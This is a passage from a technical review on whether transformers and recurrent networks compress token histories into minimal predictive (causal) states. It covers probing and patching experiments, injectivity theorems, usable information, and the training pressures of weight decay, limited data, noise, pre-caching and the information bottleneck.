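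The parity shortcut uses the number of 1s, which is a finer variable than the state. This could explain why the transformers made errors on test strings with an unusual number of 1s, since a feedforward layer that has learned which totals are odd may give the wrong answer for a total that was rare in training. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, made no such errors. Liu and colleagues looked at some attention patterns but did not fully work out the trained models' mechanisms.

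Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for the mechanism directly. They generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements of three objects, and another million for five objects, then trained language models to give the order of the objects after every step. Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, a small model already trained on ordinary text. If a model applied the rearrangements one at a time, a probe should recover the correct order for one more step with each layer. If it combined neighbouring blocks, as in Liu and colleagues' construction, the number of steps for which the probe recovers the order should double with each layer.

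The probes showed roughly exponential growth, and Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. They also ran the models on a sequence with a changed first move and restored the original vectors for an initial stretch of tokens at a single layer. In higher layers, they could restore exponentially longer stretches without affecting the answer, because the information had already moved to later positions.

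Some models combined this method with a heuristic. Any rearrangement can be made by a series of swaps, and the number of swaps it takes is either always odd or always even. Heads in the early layers attended to the odd rearrangements. The number of these determines whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders. In one such model, trained on three objects, the clearest of these heads favoured odd rearrangements at 90.1% of the sequence lengths tested. In a model without the heuristic, no head did so at more than 3.3% of lengths. Changing the order of the training data was enough to change which mechanism a model learned.

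In the pure block-combining method, a middle-layer vector summarizes only the recent part of the history. After three rounds, it contains the combined effect of the last eight rearrangements. In a longer sequence, neither this effect nor the current order of the objects determines the other. The full state appears only once the blocks reach back to the beginning. Li and colleagues caution that their tests can rule out mechanisms but can't prove that a model uses exactly the one they describe. Their training targets also forced the final vector to contain the state.

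Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found recomputation in a transformer trained only to predict the next token. The source, called Mess3, has three hidden states, each of which favours one of three tokens. An ideal observer would multiply the current belief by a matrix for each new token. The one-layer transformer instead rebuilt an approximate belief at each position with a sum:

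r = π + Σₛ (πₛ − π).

The vector π holds the long-run probabilities of the hidden states. The vector πₛ holds the probabilities of the current hidden state for an observer who has seen only the token at position s. Each token therefore adds a correction that doesn't depend on the other tokens, and attention can compute all the corrections at once.

Older tokens matter less because the hidden state may have changed since. If the source moves to each of the other two states with probability x, a token's correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step. For x = 0.15 the factor is 0.55, so a token five places back has about 5% of the weight of the current one. The trained model's attention weights followed this pattern closely. When x is above 1/3, the factor is negative and the corrections alternate in sign. A single head cannot produce negative weights, and the model with one head predicted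 less well. The model with two heads learned to add the corrections at even distances and subtract those at odd distances.

The sum differs from the correct belief because evidence from different tokens doesn't combine by simple addition. The feedforward layer transforms the sum into a close approximation of the correct belief, using only the vector at the current position. The belief therefore appears at the end of the computation at each position, and the next position computes its own belief from the tokens.

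Large language models can postpone even more of the work. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave models short stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. They then asked what one character believed a container held. (These are the characters' beliefs, not belief states.) Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the main model in the study, answered 95% of these questions correctly when the characters could not see each other's actions.

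As it read the story, the model gave each character, object and drink a label for its order of appearance, but did not yet work out any answers. At the word "beer", layers 33 to 38 held the labels of Bob and the bottle alongside the label "first drink". After the question, the last position used the labels of the character and object in the question to find the matching drink label. It held this label in layers 34 to 52 and fetched the drink itself between layers 52 and 56.

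Prakash and colleagues established this by copying vectors from one run of the model into another. In one test, the correct answer was "coffee", the second drink in the story. They replaced the vector at the last position with one from another story, where the correct answer was "tea", the first drink. When they did this above layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. At those layers, the copied vector contained a pointer to the first drink, which the model used to retrieve the answer from the original story.

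Each such experiment used 80 pairs of templated stories, limited to those the model answered questions about correctly. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the arrangement suits a model that has no access to later text, because labelled entries can help answer many possible questions, while answers prepared in advance would mostly go unused. The relevant facts sit at several positions in the cache, so a search for a summary of the story in a single vector would miss much of what the model uses. The cache entries also hold more than raw tokens. For example, the vector at "beer" already contains the labels of the person and the container.

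A model that writes out intermediate results can also keep a summary in the text it writes. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained transformers to add up to 20 numbers modulo 5. When the model wrote the running totals after the numbers, and could read its own earlier totals, it needed about 1,700 training examples. When it had to give the running total as each number arrived, it needed about 2 million.

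## Does a trained transformer ever merge two histories, and how could one tell?

In exact arithmetic, a decoder-only transformer, the kind used for language modelling, almost surely maps different prompts to different last-token vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*. A map with this property is called injective. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random initial parameters, and the result holds both before and after training.

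### Why collisions have probability zero

The proof fixes a pair of prompts and considers how many parameter settings would give both the same vector.

1. Let h(θ) be the squared distance between the two last-token vectors when the network has parameters θ. The network consists of sums, products, exponentials, divisions by positive numbers and smooth activation functions. All of these are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point, so h is analytic too.
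2. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume. The solutions of x² + y² = 1, for example, form a curve with no area.
3. One setting with different vectors therefore rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, switch off every layer, so that the vector is just the token's embedding plus the position's, and choose embeddings that differ. If they differ only earlier, set one attention head to put nearly all its weight on the first mismatch and copy information about the token there.
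4. Random initialization from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, has probability zero of hitting a set of measure zero. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so with probability one no pair collides.
5. A step of gradient descent is also an analytic map, and outside a set of measure zero it is locally invertible. It can stretch and bend regions of parameter space, but it can't flatten a region with volume into one without. After any finite number of steps the parameters still have a density, and step 4 applies again.

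The vocabulary and the context length must be finite, and the step sizes must lie between 0 and 1. Batches can be any size. The activation functions must be analytic, which excludes ReLU because its graph has a corner, but all 18 well-known models that Nikolaou and colleagues checked use analytic ones. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to every layer and to other smooth optimizers such as Adam. It does not cover weight or gradient clipping, or low-precision training. On a real computer the parameters can take only finitely many values, so an event of measure zero can happen.

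### An exception for repeated tokens

Anyone can build a collision by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. Another exception needs no special parameters and comes from how the model encodes position. The proof assumes that the model adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. Most current models instead use rotary embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so position affects only the attention weights.

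*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a transformer without position encodings gives the same output at every position when all the tokens are the same. All the value vectors are equal, so any weighted average of them is that same vector, and the other operations treat each position separately. The argument also covers rotary embeddings, since they change only the attention weights. Runs of the same token with different lengths therefore get the same final vector, whatever the model's parameters are.

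On the Even Process, such a model would merge histories that a perfect predictor must distinguish. An observer who joins at an unknown point should assign another 1 a probability of 3/4 after a single 1 and 2/3 after 11, but the model must give the same probability in both cases. A special token at the start of every text removes the problem because the tokens are then no longer all identical. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) reports that such a token fixed counting failures on familiar lengths in models with rotary embeddings and in models with no position encoding.

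### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They collected 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, and compared the last-token vectors of all pairs, about 5 billion in total. No two vectors were within 0.000001 of each other, the threshold for a collision. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. This gave more than 343 billion pairs for each of two models, again without a collision.

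One of their tests comes close to testing for compression. They took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and ended each with "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is "dog" whatever the passage was about, yet no two vectors in Llama's last layer were less than 6.2 apart. But the passages are not in the same causal state, because later text could return to their subjects.

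Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits caused no collisions either. Von Strauss rounded the vectors instead. If the closest two vectors are a distance m apart, they stay distinct as long as each moves by less than m/2. Rounding every coordinate to a multiple of δ moves a vector with d coordinates by at most √d · δ/2, so a step δ smaller than m/√d causes no collisions. On prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts, the vectors of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had no collisions at 8 bits and 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. The largest coordinate in each layer set the step size, so a few outliers may have made the rounding coarse for the other coordinates. Rounding also merges vectors that are close, whether or not their histories have the same future.

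Long contexts can make a transformer merge histories that it should keep apart. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) considers two sequences that are identical except that one repeats the last token once more. Under certain conditions, their final vectors get closer as the sequences grow, until the difference is too small for floating-point numbers to represent. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) proves more general continuity results for decoder-only transformers. In the Even Process, adding one more 1 to a history that ends in a 0 and a long run of 1s always changes the state, so a model that could no longer tell the two histories apart would lose a distinction it needs for prediction.

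### Does the argument apply to recurrent networks?

Attention matters only in step 3 of the proof, so the argument should carry over to recurrent networks with smooth activations such as tanh. This is an inference from the transformer proof; neither Nikolaou and colleagues nor von Strauss states it as a theorem. After a given number of tokens, the recurrent state is an analytic function of the parameters, so two histories produce the same state either for all parameter settings or for almost none.

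A simple rule shows how to choose weights that separate the histories. Let A be 1 and B be 2, start from zero, and at each step multiply the current number by ten and add the new value. AAB gives 112, ABA gives 121, and no two histories give the same number. A tanh unit is nearly linear for small inputs, so with the values scaled down far enough, it can approximate this rule well enough to separate any finite set of histories. *State space models can express n-gram languages* (2023) proves the corresponding fact for state-space models, that for any finite set of distinct inputs, some choice of weights gives each input a different state. Step 5 would still require checking that the training updates do not flatten regions of parameter space.

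*Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) proves that, under strong conditions, a recurrent model's state determines the state of the physical system it observes. This is an injectivity theorem, but for a map from physical states rather than token histories.

If the inference is right, a network with a fixed-size state need not merge histories as long as its numbers have unlimited precision. But the rule above needs twenty digits for twenty tosses, and a 16-bit number can take only 65,536 values.

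### Injectivity makes sufficiency trivial

If no two histories share a vector, the vector determines the history and therefore the probability of every future, which makes it a sufficient statistic. It also puts every history in its own class, which is the finest possible refinement of the causal states. A randomly initialized transformer gives each history its own vector as easily as a trained one, even though it predicts nothing useful. The broad definition of a belief state in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* covers almost any transformer's final vector, because it doesn't limit the computation needed to extract predictions from the vector.

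The model's predictions don't merge exactly either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how a small change to the proof extends it from vectors to next-token distributions. A transformer trained on the Even Process might give a 1 a probability of 0.5002 after one history that leads to state A and 0.4997 after another. If two histories counted as merged only when their predictions were exactly equal, every history would be a separate causal state of the model's own output.

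This is compatible with the theorem of Hu and colleagues. Their perfect predictor has the same final vector after A as after B, but its parameters belong to the exceptional set, which gradient descent from a random start almost surely never reaches. Training can still come very close to that set. Two vectors that differ by a billionth are distinct, as the injectivity theorem requires, but the later layers may be unable to use the difference. Neither theorem gives the size of the difference.

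### Usable information

What matters, then, is how much a reader with limited abilities can get out of a vector. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) turns this into a measure. Choose a family V of decoders, such as all linear models. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average log loss that any decoder in the family achieves on a variable Y without seeing the vector R, and let H_V(Y|R) be the lowest loss when it does see R. The usable information, or V-information, that R contains about Y is

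I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R).

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. *Conditional probing* (2021) points out that any two representations related by a one-to-one map are then equally useful, so the raw text, an encrypted copy and a vector computed injectively from the text would all get the same score. If V is restricted, their scores can differ. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) explains that for linear decoders and squared error, the measure becomes R², the share of the variance that the decoder accounts for. Processing, such as decrypting a message, can increase usable information but never mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes this as making existing information more usable without creating any.

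For example, suppose a decoder for the Even Process estimates the causal state by comparing one number with one threshold and giving a fixed probability for each side. If the number is the parity of the current run of 1s, the decoder gets all 0.918 bits of information about the state. If the number is the run length, the best threshold lies between 0 and 1. A length of 0 always means state A, but the two states are equally likely among longer runs, so the decoder gets only 0.252 bits. A layer that replaces the run length with its parity therefore adds 0.667 bits of usable information about the state, even though it discards 2 bits of information about the past.

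In language models, a vector determines far more about the input than a decoder can extract from it. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained decoders for roughly 24 hours on an H100 chip to reconstruct a model's input from the final vector at the last position. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the decoder got 34.8% of tokens right when the input had 16 tokens and 5.3% when it had 512. In a smaller transformer with 512 tokens of input, training on next-token prediction raised the score only from 4.7% to 5.0%. A transformer trained to reproduce its input reached 33.5%, so the architecture can make the input much easier to decode than next-token prediction did.

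Exact reconstruction is possible using the vectors from every position. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered all of 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small this way, and Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, recovered 97.5% of 10-token prompts from the same model. Both methods had to recover only one new token from each vector, given the tokens before it. These results show that the full set of vectors preserves the text in a recoverable form, but not that the last vector alone does.

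### Six tests on two histories

The histories 110011 and 001111 both end in state A, because an even number of 1s follows the last 0 in each, so they have the same future. Their final runs of 1s have lengths 2 and 4. A third history, 000111, has a final run of length 3 and ends in state B. All three have six tokens and end in 11, so neither position nor the last two tokens can explain a difference between their vectors.

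The table gives the expected results for the first two histories in a model that has learned the process. These results depend on what the vector at the sixth position contains in usable form.

| Test | Only the causal state | The causal state and the run length |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the causal state | A for both | A for both |
| Measure the distance between the vectors | Close to zero | Clearly above zero |
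| Decode the run length | No better than chance | 2 and 4 |
| Erase the run length | Nothing to erase | Higher loss only if later layers use it |
| Swap the vectors | Same predictions | Same predictions unless later layers use the run length |
| Compare continuations | Same probabilities | Same probabilities |

If a probe can decode the causal state from the vector, the network has made the state usable by that kind of decoder. The network need not have discarded anything, though, because every sufficient summary determines the causal state. Judging what the network contributed also requires a baseline. *Conditional probing* tests how much better a probe does with both the vector and a baseline, such as the token embeddings, than with the baseline alone. An untrained transformer is another useful baseline, since it also preserves the history. If the probe fails, a more powerful decoder might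 still succeed.

The spread of vectors within a causal state measures redundancy more directly. If the vector stored only the run length on a linear scale, 110011 and 001111 would be twice as far from each other as either is from 000111. With many histories, the experimenter can compare the variance within states to the variance between them. Von Strauss found that vectors get longer with depth, so he also divides distances by the average vector length in each layer. Even then, a later layer may amplify a small difference or ignore a large one. *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity* (2025) uses more general measures of collapse, such as the diversity of the vectors and how well a classifier separates similar tokens. These measures can't distinguish harmless compression, such as merging 001111 with 110011, from damage, such as merging 001111 with 000111.

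To look for defunct information, the experimenter trains a decoder to predict the run length from vectors in state A alone. Using only one state prevents information about the state itself from raising the score. The run length has 2 bits of entropy within a state, so the usable information lies between 0 and 2 bits. A high score means the vectors keep a distinction that optimal prediction doesn't require. A low score could mean that the network removed the distinction or that the distinction was never in a readable form. Scores from lower layers help show which explanation is right.

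Erasing the run length tests whether the rest of the network depends on it. The experimenter removes the directions that the decoder reads, runs the remaining layers and measures the loss. The result depends on the layer. If a network first finds the run length and then its parity, erasing the length between these steps also destroys the state. If the model then predicts from the overall frequency of 1s, its loss rises by 0.252 bits per token. Erasing the length after the second step doesn't change the loss. In a transformer, though, the loss may also stay the same because a higher layer retrieves the information from the cache again.

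The choice of directions matters too, and sensitivity to small changes is a poor guide to which directions a model can do without. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, identified the 128 directions in which small changes to a middle-layer vector most affect the loss. In three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, removing these directions changed the next-token distribution by only 0.06 to 0.20 nats of Kullback–Leibler divergence, while keeping only these directions changed it by 5 to 10 nats. GPT-2 models showed the opposite pattern. Bell used only 200 samples to find the directions in the larger models, and the directions were not stable across the two halves of the sample.

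A swap replaces the vector for 110011 at one layer with the vector for 001111. If the predictions stay the same, the later layers may treat the two histories as equivalent, even if the vectors differ. The test needs the third history, 000111, as a control. Swapping in its vector should raise the probability of a 1 from 1/2 to 1. If this second swap has no effect, the later layers are probably computing the state from the cache, and the first swap doesn't show whether they treat the two histories as equivalent.

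Some experiments swap only the part of a vector that is supposed to encode a particular variable, which requires a map from vectors to variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that a randomly initialized transformer is almost surely injective at every layer when the vectors at all positions are taken together. A map from these vectors to the causal state therefore exists even before training, if the map can be arbitrarily complex. The complexity of the map used in a swap must be limited for the same reason that a probe's must.

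An experimenter can compare continuations without access to the model's vectors. The experimenter feeds the model each history followed by the same string and multiplies the probabilities of the string's tokens. After both 110011 and 001111, the continuations 00, 01, 10 and 11 should have probabilities 1/4, 1/4, 0 and 1/2. Some sources require strings of more than one token, because different causal states can share a next-token distribution. The model's probabilities after the two histories are unlikely to match exactly, so the comparison needs a tolerance, such as the difference between two separately trained copies of the model on the same history.

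It makes sense to test first whether a model predicts the same futures after equivalent histories, although a model that keeps every token can pass this test perfectly. If a model predicts different futures after 110011 and 001111, it has not learned that these histories are equivalent. A difference between their vectors may then be the source of its mistaken predictions rather than redundant information.

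## What in training could push a transformer to compress?

Training lowers a model's average log loss, and that loss depends only on the probabilities the model assigns. Let h be a history, p(x|h) the true probability that token x comes next, and q(x|h) the model's estimate. The expected loss after h is

−Σₓ p(x|h) log q(x|h) = H[X|h] + D(p‖q).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the next token, which depends only on the source. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted distributions, which is zero when they match. The model's internal vector doesn't appear in the formula, so it can affect the loss only by changing the predicted distribution, q.

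Suppose the vector sorts histories into the classes of a summary R that refines the causal states. The class then determines p, so a model with a flexible enough output computation can set q equal to p after every history. For any such R, its average loss is then H[X|C], the uncertainty that remains given the causal state C.

The gradient of the expected loss is zero at each of these solutions, so it doesn't move the parameters from a finer summary towards a coarser one. Any pressure to compress must come from something other than this gradient.

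### Limited width and precision

A vector with finitely many possible values can distinguish only finitely many histories, but the limit is high. A vector of 4,096 coordinates with 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes at most 16.6 bits, so the vector could nominally store about 3,900 tokens verbatim.

The usable room in a vector is much smaller, because later layers have to read what it stores with fairly simple operations. When useful features fill that room, gradient descent should favour features that lower the loss over defunct information. A source with a handful of causal states has far too few useful features to fill it. The limit also applies to each vector separately, so even if a narrow vector drops a distinction at one position, attention may be able to rebuild it from the cache at the next.

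*Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) argues instead that a model with finitely many parameters can't have a separate rule for every history, so many histories must lead to the same future behaviour and form an effective state. But the paper defines a state by the model's outputs. In its experiment, an untrained transformer chose almost uniformly at every decision point, and nearly all histories fell into a single state. By the injectivity theorem, such a model still gives each history its own vector. A model also doesn't need a separate rule to copy each history, since a single attention head can copy any token with the same weights.

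### Weight decay and simplicity

Weight decay shrinks all the parameters slightly at every training step. In AdamW, a standard optimizer, each step subtracts γλθ from a parameter θ, where γ is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.1 as the usual value of λ. If a weight carries only defunct information, the loss gives it no gradient on average, so nothing counteracts the decay. With λ at 0.1 and a constant learning rate of 0.0003, the weight would shrink to 5% of its original size after 100,000 steps.

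Few weights serve only to carry information that is useless for prediction. A head that copies useful tokens will often copy useless ones with the same weights, and the residual connection carries a vector from layer to layer without any weights to shrink. Weight decay also penalizes large parameters rather than fine distinctions. If positions are stored as plain numbers, a network can find the run length in the Even Process with one subtraction, but needs a further nonlinear step to find its parity. Run length, the finer summary, may therefore incur a smaller penalty than parity.

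Gradient descent tends to fit simple functions before complicated ones. This simplicity bias has the same problem, because a coarse partition can require a complicated function.

Han and colleagues trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay. They found that more weight decay made the representations easier to separate linearly and reduced overfitting. They also cite earlier work in which weight decay led to low-rank attention layers. Such layers pass information between positions along fewer directions, so weight decay could limit both what later positions read from the cache and what reaches the final vector. None of these measurements shows that equivalent histories merge, and representations that partition histories very finely can still be linearly separable. Han and colleagues also say that when a model sees its training data only once, weight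 decay mainly helps optimization stay stable and converge.

### Limited data

A model needs less training data if it treats equivalent histories alike. Suppose it predicts the eleventh toss of the unknown coin from a table of counts, with one row for each class of histories. If a row has n examples, the error in its estimated probability adds about 1/(2n) nats of excess loss. Common rows are used more often but also have more examples, so the average excess loss is about K/(2N) nats for K rows and N training sequences. Ten tosses can produce 1,024 sequences but only 11 count differences. With a million training sequences, a table of sequences would have about 0.0005 nats of excess loss, and a table of differences about 0.000005.

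This advantage appears only on new data. On the training sequences, the larger table has the lower loss because it also fits chance patterns in the sample. Repeated passes over a small dataset can therefore push a model towards finer distinctions. Large-scale pretraining often uses each text only once, so each batch is new data.

Even then, the saving requires only that the network make the same predictions for equivalent histories. A network that computes the count difference in one coordinate and predicts from it gets the full saving, even if other coordinates record the order of the tosses.

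Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether trained models carry over what they learn from one history to an equivalent one. They gave each true state of a source a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the model on a few labelled histories, and checked whether it gave the same label to other histories that ended in the same state. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the model's answers are uninformative.

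In one task, a walker moves left, moves right or stays put among five positions in a row. After next-token training, a transformer's top prediction was always a legal move, but its score rose from 0.268 to just 0.483. Recurrent and state-space models scored between 0.571 and 0.782. On the board game Othello, the transformer scored 0.708 without pretraining and 0.703 with it. Next-token training thus gave the transformer some tendency to generalize across equivalent histories in the walker task, but none in Othello.

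### Noise

Dropout, which sets randomly chosen coordinates to zero during training, can make storing redundant information increase errors. The effect is easier to calculate for Gaussian noise. Suppose a vector of length 1 stores a two-valued state as +1 or −1 along one direction. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to each coordinate, the sign along that direction gives the wrong state 2.3% of the time. If the length stays at 1 but half of the squared length stores defunct information, the signal for the state shrinks to 0.71 and the error rate rises to 7.9%.

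Noise of this kind affects whichever vectors it is applied to, which can include both the final vector and the vectors behind the cache. But a small amount of defunct information does little harm. If it takes up 1% of the squared length, the error rate rises only from 2.28% to 2.33%. Dropout can also encourage a different kind of redundancy, because storing a useful feature in several coordinates can protect it. Many developers of large language models don't use dropout in pretraining.

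Random batches add another kind of noise. Even a perfect predictor gets a nonzero gradient from an individual token because the token is random, though the gradient averages to zero over many tokens. The parameters can therefore move among solutions with the same expected loss. They may drift towards solutions that are less sensitive to small parameter changes, but those solutions don't necessarily have the coarsest partitions.

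### The output layer

The output layer uses only the final vector, and uses it only to compute the probabilities of the next token. Training therefore puts a more specific pressure to compress on the final vector than on the cache.

*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) analyses this pressure in a simplified model, which replaces the network with a free vector for each context and adds a small penalty on the squared size of these vectors and of the output weights. As the penalty goes to zero, the vectors for contexts that allow exactly the same set of next tokens converge to the same direction. This happens because impossible tokens need ever lower scores for the loss to approach its minimum. The part of each vector that rules them out grows without limit, while the part that sets the odds among possible tokens stays finite, so the first part determines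 the direction in the limit.

On the Even Process, this would give one direction for state A, where both tokens are possible, and another for state B, where only a 1 is possible. On other sources, the directions are coarser than the causal states. An observer of the Zero-One-Random process who has seen a single 0 should give the next token a 1/3 probability of being 0, and after a single 1 that probability should be 2/3. Both tokens are possible in each case, so the directions would converge, but the finite part would still keep the different odds.

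Zhao and colleagues saw the predicted pattern in a four-layer transformer trained on simplified children's stories. The data had about 400 distinct contexts and a vocabulary of 104 tokens, fewer than the 128 coordinates in the model's vectors. They trained the model until the loss was within about 0.0001 of its minimum. Large language models are far from these conditions. Their vocabularies usually have many more tokens than their vectors have coordinates, most long contexts occur only once, and weight decay acts on the parameters rather than directly on the vectors.

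Vafa and colleagues found a related tendency in all five types of model they tested. After fine-tuning on new tasks, the models gave more similar answers to histories from different states if those states allowed the same next tokens. For the walker, this means grouping the three middle positions, which all allow every move. These positions are different causal states, because they differ in how soon the walker can reach an end.

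The output layer can also let through much irrelevant detail. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni et al., 2026) tested three models that accept images and text by showing them pictures and asking for a one-word answer to whether a certain object was present. Linear probes on the residual stream recovered nearly everything about the scenes, including the colours and number of background objects. The scores for "yes" and "no" contained mainly information that affected the answer, such as how blurred the image was. But probes that could read the scores of more tokens also recovered details the question hadn't mentioned, such as the object's material. Small differences between the scores of improbable tokens barely affect the loss, so training does little to stop these scores from varying with irrelevant details. Some of those details might still be relevant to a follow-up question.

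### Does pretraining compress anyway?

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence that training pushes transformers to compress. They estimated how much information the vectors of OLMo2 models contain about the input and about the tokens that follow. In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the following tokens rose early in training, and information about the input fell once the loss began to level off. The 32-billion-parameter model followed the same path, but the 1-billion-parameter model did not achieve the later compression. Across 47 open models, the ratio of output information to input information had a correlation of 0.52 with benchmark performance.

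These measurements cover at most four tokens of context, because longer strings are too rare in the sample, so they can't show whether a model merges long histories with the same future. Input information is estimated as the spread of all vectors minus their average spread for a given input. This estimate falls if a model forgets the current token, but also if the vectors for that token spread out because they contain more of the earlier context. Conklin and colleagues found that better models had proportionally less information about single tokens and more about short sequences, which fits the second explanation. With three- and four-token contexts, input and output information fell together, whereas harmless compression would leave output information unchanged.

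Conklin and colleagues treat a ratio of 1 as optimal, but it can't be achieved for some sources. For the Golden Mean Process, even the causal state, which is the smallest sufficient summary, has a ratio of only 0.27. They acknowledge that the true limit can be stricter than the one they use.

### What favours keeping information

Layers only add to the residual stream, so a feature stays there unless a later layer computes it and adds its exact negative. That layer also has to detect when the feature is no longer needed. In the source that emits a letter, a dash and the same letter again, the letter is useful for prediction only until it appears the second time. To erase it then, a network would have to track the current position in the block, and erasing it would not lower the log loss.

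*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* argues that transformers have no inherent pressure to compress past tokens into a compact state, because attention lets them look those tokens up.

Training on later predictions also favors keeping detail at earlier positions. The loss at position j depends on the vectors at earlier positions through attention, so training sends gradients back to them. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call it pre-caching when a position computes something that only later positions need. Their alternative explanation, "breadcrumbs", is that features useful for the current prediction also happen to be useful later. To test between these explanations, they trained "myopic" models, in which the loss at one position sends no gradient to the vectors at earlier positions.

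The first experiment used a task where pre-caching should help. Each position receives a random number x and a switch. The model must output x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions if it is on. Computing each sine when its number arrives is much easier than computing ten at once.

With the switch on only 1% of the time, a given sine has a 90% chance of never being needed. The ordinary transformer still did well, with a scaled loss of 0.096. The myopic one had a loss of 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. In a model trained with the switch on 30% of the time, the last layer's vector still contained the current sine and many of the earlier numbers. The current output needed none of these individually, and only the output layer filtered them out.

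Pre-caching mattered less in ordinary text. A small GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 nats with normal training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 when it could not use earlier positions. Most of the benefit of context therefore didn't require gradients from later positions. Wu and colleagues found that pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third explanation. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if training teaches it to compute a feature where the feature is useful, it may compute the feature elsewhere too. They call this circuit sharing. For any vector in the network, they split the training gradient into three parts that add up to the whole:

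- the direct part, which passes through that vector to the prediction of the next token;
- the pre-cached part, which passes through it to later predictions;
- the shared part, which doesn't pass through it at all but changes the weights that compute it.

They applied this method to a transformer trained on Othello and compared squares that affect which moves are legal next with squares that don't. Positive values in the table mean that a part of the gradient helped the model represent a square.

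| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move (95% interval) | Other squares (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The direct part had no clear effect on the other squares, but the pre-cached and shared parts were enough for the model to learn them. Probes were still more accurate on the relevant squares, and the gap grew with depth, as one would expect if the output layer has more influence on higher layers.

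The importance of pre-caching varies with the task. Rofin and colleagues found that small models trained on children's stories had a loss of 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training, although both represented simple syntax about equally well. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on artificial grammars prepared mainly for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths held considerable information about tokens further ahead.

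Gradients from later positions reach an earlier position only through the vectors that attention reads. They therefore affect the cache and the layers below the last, but not the final vector, which receives gradients only through the output layer. Gradients from later positions train the model to keep information that might be useful later, but not to erase information after its last use.

### An explicit price on memory

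A training objective can include a charge for information about the past. The information bottleneck, the framework that Conklin and colleagues use, chooses a summary R that minimizes

I[past; R] − β I[R; future],

where I is mutual information and β sets how many bits of memory one bit of predictive information is worth. The rule that assigns histories to summaries may be random.

In *Optimal Causal Inference* (2007), Still, Crutchfield and Ellison prove that this method recovers the causal states in the limit of exact prediction. As β grows, the penalty for losing predictive information outweighs any reduction in memory, so only sufficient summaries remain. The penalty on memory then selects the smallest of these, which by the uniqueness theorem is the causal-state partition if R is a function of the history. If R is assigned randomly, it may also contain noise, which is not penalized because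 it carries no information about the past.

The price can be arbitrarily small, but it can't be zero. Without it, Still and colleagues show, all equally predictive partitions tie. The Even Process illustrates the difference:

| Summary | Bits about the past | Bits about the future | Objective at β = 0.5 | Objective at β = 2 | Objective at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
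| Causal state | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.459 | −0.918 | −8.265 |
| Run of 1s since the last 0 | 2.918 | 0.918 | 2.459 | 1.082 | −6.265 |
| Full history of 1,000 tokens | about 668 | 0.918 | about 668 | about 666 | about 659 |

At β = 0.5, the penalty on memory is so large that keeping nothing is best. Above β = 1, the causal state has the lowest value, and the run length is always exactly 2 bits worse. The threshold depends on the source. For the Golden Mean Process, the causal state holds much less information about the future than about the past, so it beats an empty summary only when β is above about 3.65.

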